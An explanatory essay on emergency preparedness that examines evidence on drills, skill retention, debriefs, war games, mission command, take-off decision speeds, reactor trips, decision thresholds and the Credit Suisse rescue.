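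The quality of the local training is a better explanation. In Bristol, the people who had designed the course ran it for everyone in their own hospital. In Scotland, the content and realism of the drills varied widely between units. *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* (Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues, 2009) compared programmes and found that the successful ones tended to train all staff together in their own unit, teach teamwork along with clinical skills, use realistic models and have an institutional incentive to train. It compared only a few programmes after the fact, so it suggests but doesn't prove that these features made the training effective. As with the surgical checklist, the enthusiasts' results were also more likely to look good than results from a whole health system.

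Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Many babies have low Apgar scores for reasons that no drill can affect, whereas nerve injuries in shoulder dystocia depend closely on what the staff do. Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, randomised 24 Dutch maternity units to a one-day team course or none. Obstetric complications overall were no less common in the trained units. Injuries from shoulder dystocia were about half as common, though this was one of several secondary results and only just statistically significant. The evidence is therefore fairly good for drilling a specific response to a specific emergency, but much weaker for the claim that a package of drills makes births safer across a whole country.

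### How fast skills fade

*A systematic review of retention of adult advanced life support knowledge and skills in healthcare providers* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2012) found that resuscitation knowledge and skills both declined between six months and a year after training, and that skills declined faster. A nurse may therefore be able to explain good chest compressions without being able to do them. American life-support certificates typically last two years, so many people with a valid certificate have probably lost some of the skill.

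Short, frequent practice seems to work better. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned hospital staff to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. Staff practised at work on a mannequin that gave immediate feedback. After a year, the researchers tested for "excellent" resuscitation, meaning at least 90% of compressions had the right depth, rate and release.

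| Practice interval | Excellent after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| 3 months | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| 6 months | 10 of 47 (21%) |
| 12 months | 7 of 48 (15%) |

Far fewer people finished in the monthly group than in the others. If less committed staff dropped out because monthly sessions were a nuisance, the 58% partly reflects who was left. But even if all 20 or so people who appear to be missing had finished and failed, the monthly group's pass rate would still have been about a third, well above 15%.

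Some skills last longer than chest compressions do. *Management of Shoulder Dystocia: Skill Retention 6 and 12 Months After Training* (Crofts, Bartlett and colleagues, 2007) found that about half the staff could deliver a mannequin baby before training and more than four-fifths could afterwards. The share was no lower after a year. Each test was also a practice session, which would have helped staff keep the skill. Staff also pass the delivery test if they free the baby, while good compressions need a precise depth and rhythm that people can't easily judge for themselves.

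Thinking skills may be easier to lose than physical ones. Casner's later study, *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (2014), found that pilots who mostly let the automation fly kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control reasonably well. How well they kept the cognitive skills of manual flying seemed to depend on whether they stayed engaged while supervising the automation. If this holds elsewhere, an organisation that tests only whether staff remember the steps could miss a decline in their ability to judge which steps to use.

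Frequent practice also strengthens whatever the drill gets wrong, such as the Palo Verde operators' expectation that a broken tube comes with an alarm.

### The debrief

After a drill, participants can go over what they meant to do, what happened, why the two differed and what they will change. The US Army calls this an after-action review, and hospitals usually call it a debrief. Without one, people may leave a drill with the wrong idea of why it went well or badly.

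*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations over a control group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person or team with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found a similar improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

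Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%. This seems to refer to a move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, or about 0.67 standard deviations, and does not mean that people got a quarter more steps right. The practical gain depends on how much performance varied to begin with. Where everybody already scores between 90% and 95%, 0.67 standard deviations is a very small gain.

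Debriefs had similar effects for teams and individuals, in medicine and elsewhere, and in simulated and real settings. That consistency is encouraging, and debriefs are inexpensive. But most of these studies measured performance on tasks much like those people had just discussed. A debrief that reviews missed steps in a script could greatly improve performance on such tasks without helping people handle events the script doesn't cover.

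### What makes a drill carry over

Organisations that want drills to help with off-script events can make the drills less predictable. Surprise is well supported as a test, because pilots in three simulator studies did worse than their training would suggest when they didn't know what was coming. But surprise is hard to keep up. Landman's team had to invent a second experiment to catch pilots off guard, and that works only once. An airline can more easily hide which failure is coming and when, as the varied group's instructors did.

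Varied practice has the strongest evidence for improving performance in an unfamiliar event, but that evidence is a single experiment with 20 pilots. Drills should vary the features that staff might wrongly rely on. In some tube rupture drills, for example, the alarm should sound late or not at all. Varied practice is slower at first. The Dutch pilots who had it took longer to identify failures during training, so an instructor who judges a session by how smoothly it goes would tend to choose the worse method.

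Drills should also continue past the end of the usual script. Nuclear crews mostly practise the first hour of an emergency, while the harder decisions tend to come later. In the FAA's stall study, a test pilot argued that flying the aircraft properly after breaking a high-altitude stall mattered more than the initial recovery, and some airline pilots got into trouble at that stage. Armies get unscripted endings by training against an opponent who is trying to win. No trial here compared drills that stopped at the end of the script with drills that continued, so this recommendation is based on where crews run into difficulty.

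The debrief can then cover the choice of response as well as the steps. An instructor might ask what first made the crew think it was a stall, what else it could have been, and what they would have done if the warning had failed. Those questions take time, and airlines have to fit them around checks that regulators require them to standardise. It is reasonable to keep the checks predictable so that every pilot faces the same test, but the practice sessions before them don't have to be.

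## Military plans, war games and adaptation

Armed forces have more reason than surgeons or pilots to expect events their plans don't cover, because their opponent is trying to cause them. On 14 November 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War, told a conference on national emergencies that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". He said he had heard this long ago in the Army, according to the Eisenhower Library.

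Eisenhower reasoned that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so it won't happen the way anyone planned. Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* quotes the rest of the passage, in which Eisenhower advised people to discard the old plans first, but thought that anyone who had not been planning could not start again intelligently.

He illustrated the point with a story, which Hely (2019) retells in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything*. Before the First World War, Army instructors used maps of Alsace-Lorraine, on the border between France and Germany. Reformers decided the area was irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States. A few years later, American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. People are bad at guessing where the next war will be, but "worthless" seems too strong, since an officer who had studied the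 old maps would have known the terrain.

We can test Eisenhower's remark about planning by asking what planning leaves behind when the plan fails. It might leave shared knowledge (such as how far each ship can sail without refuelling), stocks (such as fuel and trained crews) and options (such as a second port). If he was right, people who planned should cope better than people who didn't when something happens that the plan didn't cover. He was wrong, or at least left something out, if detailed plans make it harder to change course.

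### Mission command

Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who led the Prussian general staff in its wars against Denmark, Austria and France, made a similar point in 1871. According to the quotations site WIST, he wrote that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. People usually shorten this to "no plan survives contact with the enemy", which leaves out his reason, that a battle changes the situation so much that the commander has to decide afresh. Moltke still planned the stage before battle in great detail, and his transport plans set out how every unit would deploy.

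Mission command, as armies now call it, grew out of this thinking. An order states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose the means. Suppose a commander orders a company to cross a certain bridge at six o'clock and hold the far bank. If the bridge is gone, the company has to ask for new orders. If the order were instead to keep the enemy out of the town until noon without going north of the railway, the company could find another crossing or block the road.

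Mission command can go wrong when subordinates know the purpose but not what their neighbours are doing. *Timeline*, a chronology of the German campaign in France in 1914, lists events that contributed to the "misapplication" of mission command. Alexander von Kluck commanded the First Army, on the outer edge of the advance. When the high command told him to guard the flank, he kept chasing the French because he thought that would serve the campaign better. He then had to turn to meet an attack from Paris, which opened a gap between his army and the next one, and British and French troops advanced into it.

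### The Naval War College games

Commanders are more likely to make compatible decisions if they have learned to think about war in the same way. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Jon Scott Logel of the US Naval War College argues that the college's war games gave the officers who fought Japan this shared way of thinking. He writes that the games taught "habits of mind" rather than predicting the war. Five days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Rear Admiral Chester Nimitz told the graduating class that the college had trained its officers to work separately and still reach decisions that supported a general plan.

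Students at the college, in Newport, Rhode Island, played both sides of a naval war under rules that set out what each ship and aircraft could do. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game". *America Adapting*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, counts 136 strategic and operational games between the world wars, 127 of them against Japan.

*Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017), a history written for the US Navy, traces several of the Navy's wartime strengths to its war games. Players lost so many aircraft that the Navy set up programmes before the war to train enough pilots. Japan did not, and its naval air power collapsed once its experienced pilots were dead. Bombs also kept knocking out carriers' flight decks in the games, so the Navy built decks that crews could repair quickly. By contrast, the Japanese carrier *Shōkaku* was damaged in the Coral Sea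 in May 1942 and missed the Battle of Midway a month later.

Players in the 1933 Big Game found that a fleet crossing the Pacific would fail unless it seized bases on the way, and the Chief of Naval Operations revised the war plan accordingly. The Marines then worked on capturing defended islands.

These are the stocks and options that Eisenhower's claim requires, and they were useful even though no game matched the actual course of the war. The knowledge also spread beyond the specialists. When the United States entered the war, all but one of the Navy's admirals had attended the college. Raymond Spruance, for example, was a cruiser officer but successfully directed carrier forces.

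The war games at the Naval War College missed a good deal, although Nimitz said in 1960 that nothing in the war had surprised the Navy except Japan's kamikaze attacks. Sea History (2020) points out that he was speaking at the college and playing to his audience. Friedman's main example of what the games missed is a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade. He thinks players neglected it because they assumed that powerful neutral countries would affect how the war was fought. The Navy's plan ended with a blockade of Japan, but War on the Rocks notes that its early versions used submarines mainly as scouts. Exercises at sea also failed to reveal the faults in American torpedoes, according to Powers in the *International Journal of Naval History*.

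Even an event that came up in the games could find the fleet unprepared. Friedman says that risky Japanese night torpedo attacks emerged clearly at Newport. Yet Allied warships fought poorly at night off Guadalcanal, and Powers cites them as an example of forces that failed to adapt to a fight they did not expect. An admiral may have seen such an attack in a game, but that would not have trained the ships' crews.

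It's hard to say how much the games contributed to the victory, because the Navy also held large exercises at sea and the United States could build far more ships than Japan. Friedman compares the college with its British counterpart, where students in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, and the Royal Navy's record in the air was less distinguished. But the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the period between the wars, which probably held the Royal Navy back more than the college's teaching did. Japan's navy also played war games, but CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says that these became deterministic and that officers used the results as evidence. The way a navy uses its games therefore probably matters as well.

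The games are also weaker evidence about events that the plans did not cover than they first appear. Almost all of them simulated a war with Japan, which the United States did later fight. The successes that Friedman credits to them, such as the supply of pilots and the repairable flight decks, came in parts of the war that the games had covered.

### Top Gun

The American services had not prepared their fighter crews for the air war they fought in Vietnam. Planners had expected to shoot down slow Soviet bombers from long range, so the main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, had no gun. Tests before the war predicted that its radar-guided missile would hit 71% of the time. In combat from 1965 to 1968, fewer than 9% of those missiles brought down an aircraft. Angevine (2020) explains in *Adapting to Disruption* that the testers had mostly fired at high-flying drones that did not manoeuvre, and had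 blamed any failures on poor maintenance or a badly run test.

American fighters shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiGs in those years and lost 55 aircraft, a kill ratio of 2.1 to 1. The ratio had been nearly 14 to 1 in the last two years of the Korean War. The Air Force decided that the problem was mostly technical and worked on its missiles, guns and warning systems. The Navy ordered a wider review, which found, among other things, that F-4 crews had little training in air combat.

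The Navy responded by setting up its Fighter Weapons School, known as Top Gun, which took its first class in March 1969. Experienced combat pilots taught the students, who practised against aircraft similar in size and performance to the MiGs. The students then returned and taught their squadrons. The United States resumed heavy bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, which allows a comparison of the two services.

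| January 1972 to January 1973 | Navy F-4s | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| MiGs shot down | 24 | 48 |
| Aircraft lost to MiGs | 2 | 24 |
| Kill ratio | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Kills with the newest heat-seeking missile | 23 of 50 firings | 4 of 31 attempted launches |
| Practice against MiG-like aircraft | From 1969 | Too late to matter |

The Navy's kill ratio before Topgun opened was about 2 to 1, according to *TOPGUN Turns 50*, a fact sheet from CNA, a research organisation that works with the school. Comparing the Navy with the Air Force is better than a simple before-and-after study, because the Air Force flew in the same war and did not improve.

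The numbers are small, though, and two more losses would have halved the Navy's kill ratio. The Navy also had a better missile, but Top Gun's training in using missiles may explain some of its high success rate. Navy pilots got good radar warning from their ships near the coast. The Air Force opened a warning centre in late July 1972, and its kill ratio then rose to almost 4 to 1. Navy crews came back for several tours, while the Air Force avoided sending anyone twice until every pilot had gone once. The average Air Force fighter pilot over North Vietnam had more than 500 hours in the aircraft in 1965 but only 240 by June 1968.

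Angevine still considers training the key difference, and Air Force crews interviewed after the war ranked it first among the reasons for the Navy's success. Training probably accounted for a large part of the difference, although nobody can separate its effect from that of the missiles and the pilots' experience.

Top Gun is good evidence for practice against a realistic opponent, but it only partly supports Eisenhower. The services' prewar plans did harm because they shaped the aircraft, missiles and training. However, the Navy still had some dogfighting expertise that its main plan did not call for. Pilots of its older F-8 fighter, which had guns, had developed their own dogfighting programme before the war, and some of them helped with the review that recommended the school. The first Top Gun class still came about four years after the first MiG battles, and a surgical team or cockpit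 crew has far less time to adapt.

### The German timetable of 1914

On 1 August 1914, as Germany mobilised for war, a message from London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to hope that he could avoid fighting France. The army's plan sent most of its troops west by rail, but he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, to send the whole army east against Russia. According to HistoryNet, Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the arrangements had taken a year to complete. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had written that plans become uncertain at first contact with the enemy, would have given a different answer.

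According to HistoryNet, Moltke did not mention an existing plan for an attack in the east. But the general staff had dropped its eastern plan in April 1913, so any copy would have been more than a year out of date. Dropping it saved the work of updating a second plan and left Germany's political leaders with one fewer option.

General von Staab, who ran the staff's railway division, thought Moltke had insulted his department. After the war he wrote a book arguing that, with notice on 1 August, he could have moved four of the seven armies east by 15 August. Barbara Tuchman's account of this appears on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Staab was defending his department's reputation and never had to carry out the move. If he was right, the episode supports Eisenhower, because the planners knew enough to make a new plan in two weeks. The railways could then have done more than the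 timetable led Moltke to believe.

Historians disagree about how much railway timetables contributed to the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable", and an H-Diplo/ISSF forum was still debating the phrase in 2017. Richard Hamilton argues that small groups of leaders chose war because of the threats they saw, and chose a plan afterwards. Van Evera, in *Cult of the Offensive*, blames a shared belief in attacking, which shaped the plans of every European power.

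Hamilton's order of events is convincing, but a plan can also influence the decision to go to war by making delay look dangerous. On 29 July, Moltke warned the German chancellor that the military situation was getting worse by the day while Russia and France prepared (Moltke, 1914, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*). Because the German plan depended on moving first, every day of diplomacy seemed dangerous. Taylor's phrase still goes too far, since the leaders could have refused to mobilise. The lack of an eastern plan probably made little difference on 1 August, because the hopeful news from London turned out within hours to be a misunderstanding.

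### Millennium Challenge 2002

In 1914 Germany's leaders found out too late that they had only one plan. An exercise can reveal such a problem earlier if the organisers let the plan fail. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week American war game that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. The US Joint Forces Command wanted to test the idea that better information would let American forces win quickly. In a scenario set in 2007, a "Blue" team played the United States against a "Red" team that resembled Iraq or Iran. The head of the command, General Buck Kernan, promised free play and said that Red could win.

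Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red. Blue sent him an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender, so he expected an attack and struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Within about ten minutes they had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier.

Van Riper had also prepared for Blue's technical advantages. Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, used flashing lights from control towers instead of radio, and relied on mission-type orders. He called this being "in command and out of control". The exercise staff had assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to cell phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. Mission command worked well here, though this was one commander in one simulation.

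According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the control staff brought most of the ships back and ruled that Blue had lost only four, a number it chose so that the exercise could continue. The report remained secret until 2024, when the Pentagon released part of it in response to a request made 11 years earlier (National Security Archive, 2024). Van Riper also records a fault in the simulation that stopped some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles, Blue lost only one ship fewer.

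Restarting the exercise was reasonable because real paratroopers and Marines were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. Blue also learned from its defeat and fought off Red's later attacks. A simulator instructor who resets the aircraft after a crash gives the crew a similar chance to learn.

The damage to the exercise came from the constraints then placed on Red. The control staff told Red to leave its air defences in the open and not to fire on Blue's transport aircraft, and refused to let it use chemical weapons. Van Riper, who had stepped down as Red's commander after six days, reports that the staff later scripted the surrender of Red's forces on two islands because Blue could not gather enough strength to attack all four. Officials then announced that the exercise had validated all 11 of the major concepts, but the command admitted in its own 752-page report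 that "the end state was scripted" and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory.

Van Riper already distrusted the concepts and wanted to show that they would fail, and Kernan told him that a real enemy would never have acted as he did. But the command's report supports his main complaint. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, apparently found the defeat the most useful part of the exercise. He called it a great lesson and later had at least 20 teams set up to play the enemy in other commands.

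### How good the evidence is

Laboratory studies of small teams offer some support for Eisenhower's claim. Members of teams that plan well before a simulated mission tend to understand the task in more similar ways and, once they are busy, to share information without being asked. But these may simply be better teams, and a mission that goes roughly as briefed doesn't test whether shared knowledge helps when the plan fails.

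The losses in Vietnam and the Pacific were real, but in every other respect the military cases are weaker evidence than the simulator studies. Arriaga's team put the same surgical teams through simulated crises with and without checklists, in random order, whereas nobody can rerun the Pacific war with admirals who never played the war games. The comparison of the Navy with the Air Force comes closest to a controlled study, but it covers only two services, which differed in several other ways. Historians also choose cases because they are famous, and much of the testimony comes from people with a reputation to protect, such as Staab.

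The evidence supports Eisenhower's claim better for stocks and options than for shared knowledge. We can trace a trained pilot or a repairable flight deck from the war game that suggested it to the battle where it mattered. Habits of mind are much harder to trace, and the officers who supposedly had them still struggled in the night battles off Guadalcanal. The case of 1914 adds the condition that planners have to keep more than one option up to date. That takes a lot of work, and a staff confident in its main plan will be tempted to stop.

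## Decisions fixed in advance: triggers and the authority to act

Keeping a second plan up to date, as Germany failed to do in 1914, helps only if somebody decides in time to use it. Checklists and emergency procedures mostly tell people how to respond to trouble. A trigger settles whether to respond, and people can write it while they are rested and have time to think. Unlike mission command, a trigger gives the person on the spot little say in what to do, but that person doesn't need permission to do it.

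### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts, whether it governs a flood evacuation, a take-off or, as with AI developers' capability thresholds, the release of a new model. A town that evacuates when the river reaches a mark on the bridge therefore needs more than the mark.

| Part | In the flood plan | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The water level at the bridge | One official watches the rain, another the river, and they disagree |
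| Threshold | The painted mark | Everyone sees the river rising, but nobody knows how high is too high |
| Action | Buses clear the six lowest streets | The alarm sounds and residents don't know where to go |
| Person authorised | The duty officer | The officer rings the mayor, who is asleep |
| Time limit | The order goes out within 15 minutes | The officer waits for one more reading, then another, until the road floods |
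| Condition for resuming | The water has stayed below the mark for 12 hours and an engineer has checked the banks | Residents drift home before the second crest, or nobody dares to let them back |

The crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261, who kept troubleshooting a faulty stabiliser, lacked the time limit.

The condition for resuming is easy to forget because it is used last, but it also affects the decision to act. An official who can't see how an evacuation would end has a good reason to put off starting one.

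### The take-off decision speed

Pilots use a trigger on every airline take-off. Once the aircraft passes a speed known as V1, the crew should continue even if an engine fails. The crew calculates V1 beforehand for that day's weight, runway and temperature.

V1 depends on the distance the aircraft needs to reach V1 and then brake to a halt, and the distance it needs to reach V1 and get safely into the air with one engine out. Raising V1 lengthens the first distance and shortens the second. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, manufacturers typically choose the V1 that makes them equal.

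V1 is mainly a time limit on the captain's decision whether to stop after an engine failure or another serious fault. The manual of Ameristar, an American charter airline, describes V1 as "the end of the Go/No-Go decision process, not the beginning", in a passage quoted by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. If nobody has braked by then, the crew has decided to go by default. Ameristar's captains keep a hand on the thrust levers until V1 even when the other pilot is flying.

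The limit has to be strict because a small delay uses up a lot of runway. According to Ameristar's manual, when a runway has no length to spare, an aircraft whose crew brakes about one second late may run off the far end at 70 knots or more. The speed is that high because an aircraft that brakes evenly still has half its initial speed after three-quarters of its stopping distance.

### What rejected take-offs show

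Pilots rarely use this trigger outside a simulator. Van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a takeoff after V1…why does it (still) happen?*, a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 1,800. At that rate, a long-haul pilot might reject one in 25 years. Almost 90% of rejections happen below 100 knots, when stopping is easy. According to *Takeoff Safety*, a set of ICAO training slides, only 2% happen above 120 knots, but these account for most of the overruns.

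Van Es collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them the crew could not stop on the runway. That figure overstates the danger of a late stop, because a late stop that ends well may never enter the accident records. For example, in February 2026 the crew of a LATAM Boeing 777 rejected the take-off after V1 because of a high engine temperature, and the aircraft taxied off the runway. Brazil's investigator decided not to look into it, according to AeroInside's *LATAM Brasil B773 at Sao Paulo on Feb 15th 2026, rejected takeoff* (2026).

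Still, continuing the takeoff would have avoided 52% of the 97 rejected-takeoff accidents and incidents in ICAO's set, and 55% of the rejections began after V1.

In 1993 the industry published a training package to teach pilots to respect V1. The rate of late-rejection accidents and serious incidents then fell by about 25%, though van Es points out that more reliable engines and better tyres may explain the drop. The share of late rejections that were wrong in hindsight fell from 51% to 44%, but the share that van Es could not classify grew from 16% to 24%. Among the classified rejections, the wrong share fell only from about 60% to 58%. If the training had mainly dissuaded pilots from needless stops, that share should have fallen further.

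The rule probably works best for engine failures, which pilots can read off their instruments. But about four-fifths of the late rejections had other causes, such as burst tyres. The rule allows a crew to stop after V1 if the aircraft is unsafe to fly, but pilots have no measurable threshold for judging that. At Frankfurt, a captain felt the worst vibration of their career, concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely and stopped. The cause was a failed tyre. Training did little to prepare pilots for such cases, because simulator sessions almost always presented rejected take-offs as engine failures at V1 (NTSB, 1990).

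Reaction time is another weakness. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study that van Es cites, pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1, and in 17% of cases they took more than four seconds to react to the first call. An aircraft gains 3 to 6 knots a second during take-off, so a crew can decide before V1 and act well after it.

Pilots can also mistake each other's actions for the signal to act. UKFSC's *DHC-8 Runway Overrun* (2026), from a British flight-safety committee, describes a first officer who saw birds just after V1 and raised the nose more slowly to stay beneath them, without telling the captain. The captain thought the first officer was abandoning the take-off, cut the power and braked.

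### When stopping after V1 was right

On 8 March 2017 an Ameristar MD-83 carrying the University of Michigan basketball team reached V1 at Ypsilanti, and the captain pulled back to lift off. The nose did not rise. Days earlier, a storm had jammed one of the elevators while the aircraft was parked, and the pilots' checks could not have revealed the jam. The captain called "abort", and the aircraft left the runway at about 115 miles an hour and hit a fence. None of the 116 people on board was seriously injured. The NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019) credits the captain's quick decision and the 1,000 feet of clear ground the airport had added beyond the runway.

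The captain's colleague was a check airman, a pilot who assesses other pilots, and was technically in command. *Exception to the Rule* (Lacagnina, 2019) reports that the check airman said "No, not above vee-one", then helped to stop the aircraft. The two had agreed before take-off that the captain would make this decision. If they had left it to whoever was in command, they might have fought over the controls.

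Neither pilot had practised a stop after V1, because Ameristar did not train for it. An airline could reasonably fear that practising this exception would encourage pilots to use it, but the exception is much safer when it depends on something a pilot can test. The Ypsilanti captain pulled the control column and nothing happened, whereas the Frankfurt captain had to guess what a vibration meant.

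### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor can shut down automatically when a preset limit is passed. Sensors measure quantities such as power and pressure, and if any quantity passes its limit, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, which engineers call a trip. Plants usually have several sensors for each quantity and require at least two to detect that the limit has been passed, so that one faulty sensor can't cause a trip or prevent one.

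Operators can also trip the reactor by hand. The IAEA, the United Nations nuclear agency, lists this as one of their duties when the automatic trip fails or a procedure calls for it. *Authority To Operate Equipment*, an extract from a US Energy Department standard, lets operators take immediate safety actions in an emergency without approval, as long as they promptly tell their supervisors. The Palo Verde operators shut their reactor down long before they had formally identified the fault.

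Operators have more freedom to trip a reactor than first officers have to stop a takeoff, because a needless trip does much less damage. The plant loses electricity sales and its equipment suffers some wear, but the reactor ends up in a safer state. A needless stop at high speed can destroy an aircraft, so airlines usually give that decision to one person. A trip doesn't end the danger, though, and the meltdown at Three Mile Island happened after the reactor had tripped.

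Operators have less freedom to depart from their licence than to trip the reactor, because the plant has already analysed a trip, while a departure could involve almost any action. In 1982 the US regulator proposed letting plants depart from licence conditions in an emergency, because those conditions could block a necessary action. It later clarified, in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, that more senior managers make this decision if they are available, even if they aren't licensed operators.

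Formal authority to stop work can fail in practice. On 11 November 2015, operators at Watts Bar in Tennessee were restarting a reactor after maintenance. The normal path for draining water from the core loop was closed for a valve repair, and the operators doubted that a smaller drain could control the water level alone. Staff in the scheduling centre urged them to carry on, and the shift manager told them to proceed. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020) reports that the level then rose uncontrollably for over an hour, though it never reached the alarm, until the operators improvised a way to bring it down.

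The plant's rule for this situation was "Stop when unsure", but it had no threshold, so anyone under pressure could decide that they were sure enough. The plant also had a condition for moving to the next stage of the start-up, but the shift manager had initialled it as met while the valve was still under repair. The authority to stop also needs protection from the people whose schedule a stop would disrupt. The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) concluded that operators there did not feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC later fined the plant's owner $903,471 over the start-up and what followed.

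### How likely the danger has to be

A simple rule shows where to set a threshold. Suppose that acting when there is no danger costs C, and failing to act when the danger is real costs L. Acting in time prevents the whole loss. If the probability of danger is p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and waiting costs p × L. Acting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 99, the threshold is 1%, so a town breaks even if it evacuates 99 times for nothing and once for a real flood.

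This version counts C only when the alarm is false. If the town pays for the buses whether or not the flood comes, the threshold becomes C / L. When acting costs 1 and the loss is 99, the threshold barely changes, from 1% to 1.01%. When acting costs 50 and the loss is 100, it rises from 33% to 50%.

The rule can justify acting on a very unreliable alarm. In the late 1990s, only about 0.5% of cargo-smoke alarms meant a real fire. Landing early is still right if a fire in flight would be more than 200 times as bad as a needless diversion, as it surely would be on a full airliner.

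If acting prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises and the rule becomes p > C / (C + e × L). In the example, an evacuation that saves half of what is at stake needs a probability of about 2%, and one that saves a tenth needs about 9%. The threshold also rises when acting is itself dangerous. When the runway is barely long enough, stopping becomes much more dangerous at V1, so past that speed a crew should stop only if nearly certain that the aircraft can't fly.

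Often nobody can estimate the probability. The rule may still give an answer, because officials only need to know whether it is above the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, disagreement among experts doesn't matter when their guesses run from 3% to 40%, but it does when they run from 0.2% to 5%. In the second case, a cheaper first step can help. Moving the buses into position might cost a tenth as much as evacuating. If it prevented nearly as much of the loss, the threshold for moving them would be about 0.1%, below every expert's guess.

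Another approach is to ignore probability and minimize the worst possible regret. Since 99 is more than 1, the town should evacuate. But the same reasoning applies every day a flood is possible, so the town would have to stay empty. The threshold rule has a similar weakness when L is a guess, because anyone can push the threshold towards zero by imagining a large enough disaster. So it is better to agree on C and L before a crisis, when fewer people have a stake in the answer.

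### Plans of the form "if this, then that"

People tend to follow through better when they tie an action to a situation in advance. Someone who wants to exercise might decide, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." Psychologists call this an implementation intention. In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found an average improvement of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one.

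*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) pooled 642 tests and found a smaller average effect of 0.36, and 0.27 for behaviour alone, according to The Behavioral Scientist. One correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes, reduced the overall average to 0.15. On that estimate, the typical planner does better than only about 56% of non-planners. The effect is probably real, but the 2006 figure was too high. Silicon Canals reports that plans tended to work better when people put them in explicit if-then form, were highly motivated and rehearsed them.

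These results probably carry over best to someone like an anaesthetist who has to remember one step at one moment. Personal plans mostly guard against forgetting and procrastination, and one person notices the situation, decides and acts. In an organisation, one person may read the signal, another may have the authority to act, and a third may lose money if that authority is used. They can also disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, which is not a problem when the trigger is a day of the week. Experiments on personal plans, such as going to the pool, don't test whether a manager will stop a profitable project.

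If-then plans also have costs, which Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer link in *Goal Implementation* to the same mechanisms as the benefits. One likely cost is that a person watching for one sign will miss another.

### Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. A resolution plan sets out how the authorities would take control of a failing bank and make its investors bear the losses while it stays open. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, the authorities would have wiped out the shareholders and turned certain bonds into new shares, a step known as a bail-in.

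In mid-March 2023 customers withdrew so much money that Credit Suisse faced immediate insolvency, according to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator. On 19 March the government used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by its larger rival, UBS, with public guarantees. The authorities did not use the bank's resolution plan, though FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning months earlier, as Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports.

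The official reason was that the plan would have done too much damage. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said winding up the bank was legally possible but "the economic damage would be considerable", according to BusinessLIVE (2023). Several American banks had just failed and markets were nervous. According to a summary by the consultancy PwC, FINMA judged the takeover the best way to calm them, and the authorities would have carried out the bail-in if the deal had collapsed that day. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn, argued that the plan had given the authorities an option they did not have ten years earlier.

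Critics object that the public took on risk that the plan had assigned to investors. GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management* reports that Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, said the plan would have made a wider group of creditors pay and needed less public support. Holders of one class of bonds also lost everything in the takeover, while shareholders, who normally lose first, received UBS shares. The Swiss government's Expert Group on Banking Stability wrote that the rescue had raised questions about whether the rules for such banks were viable.

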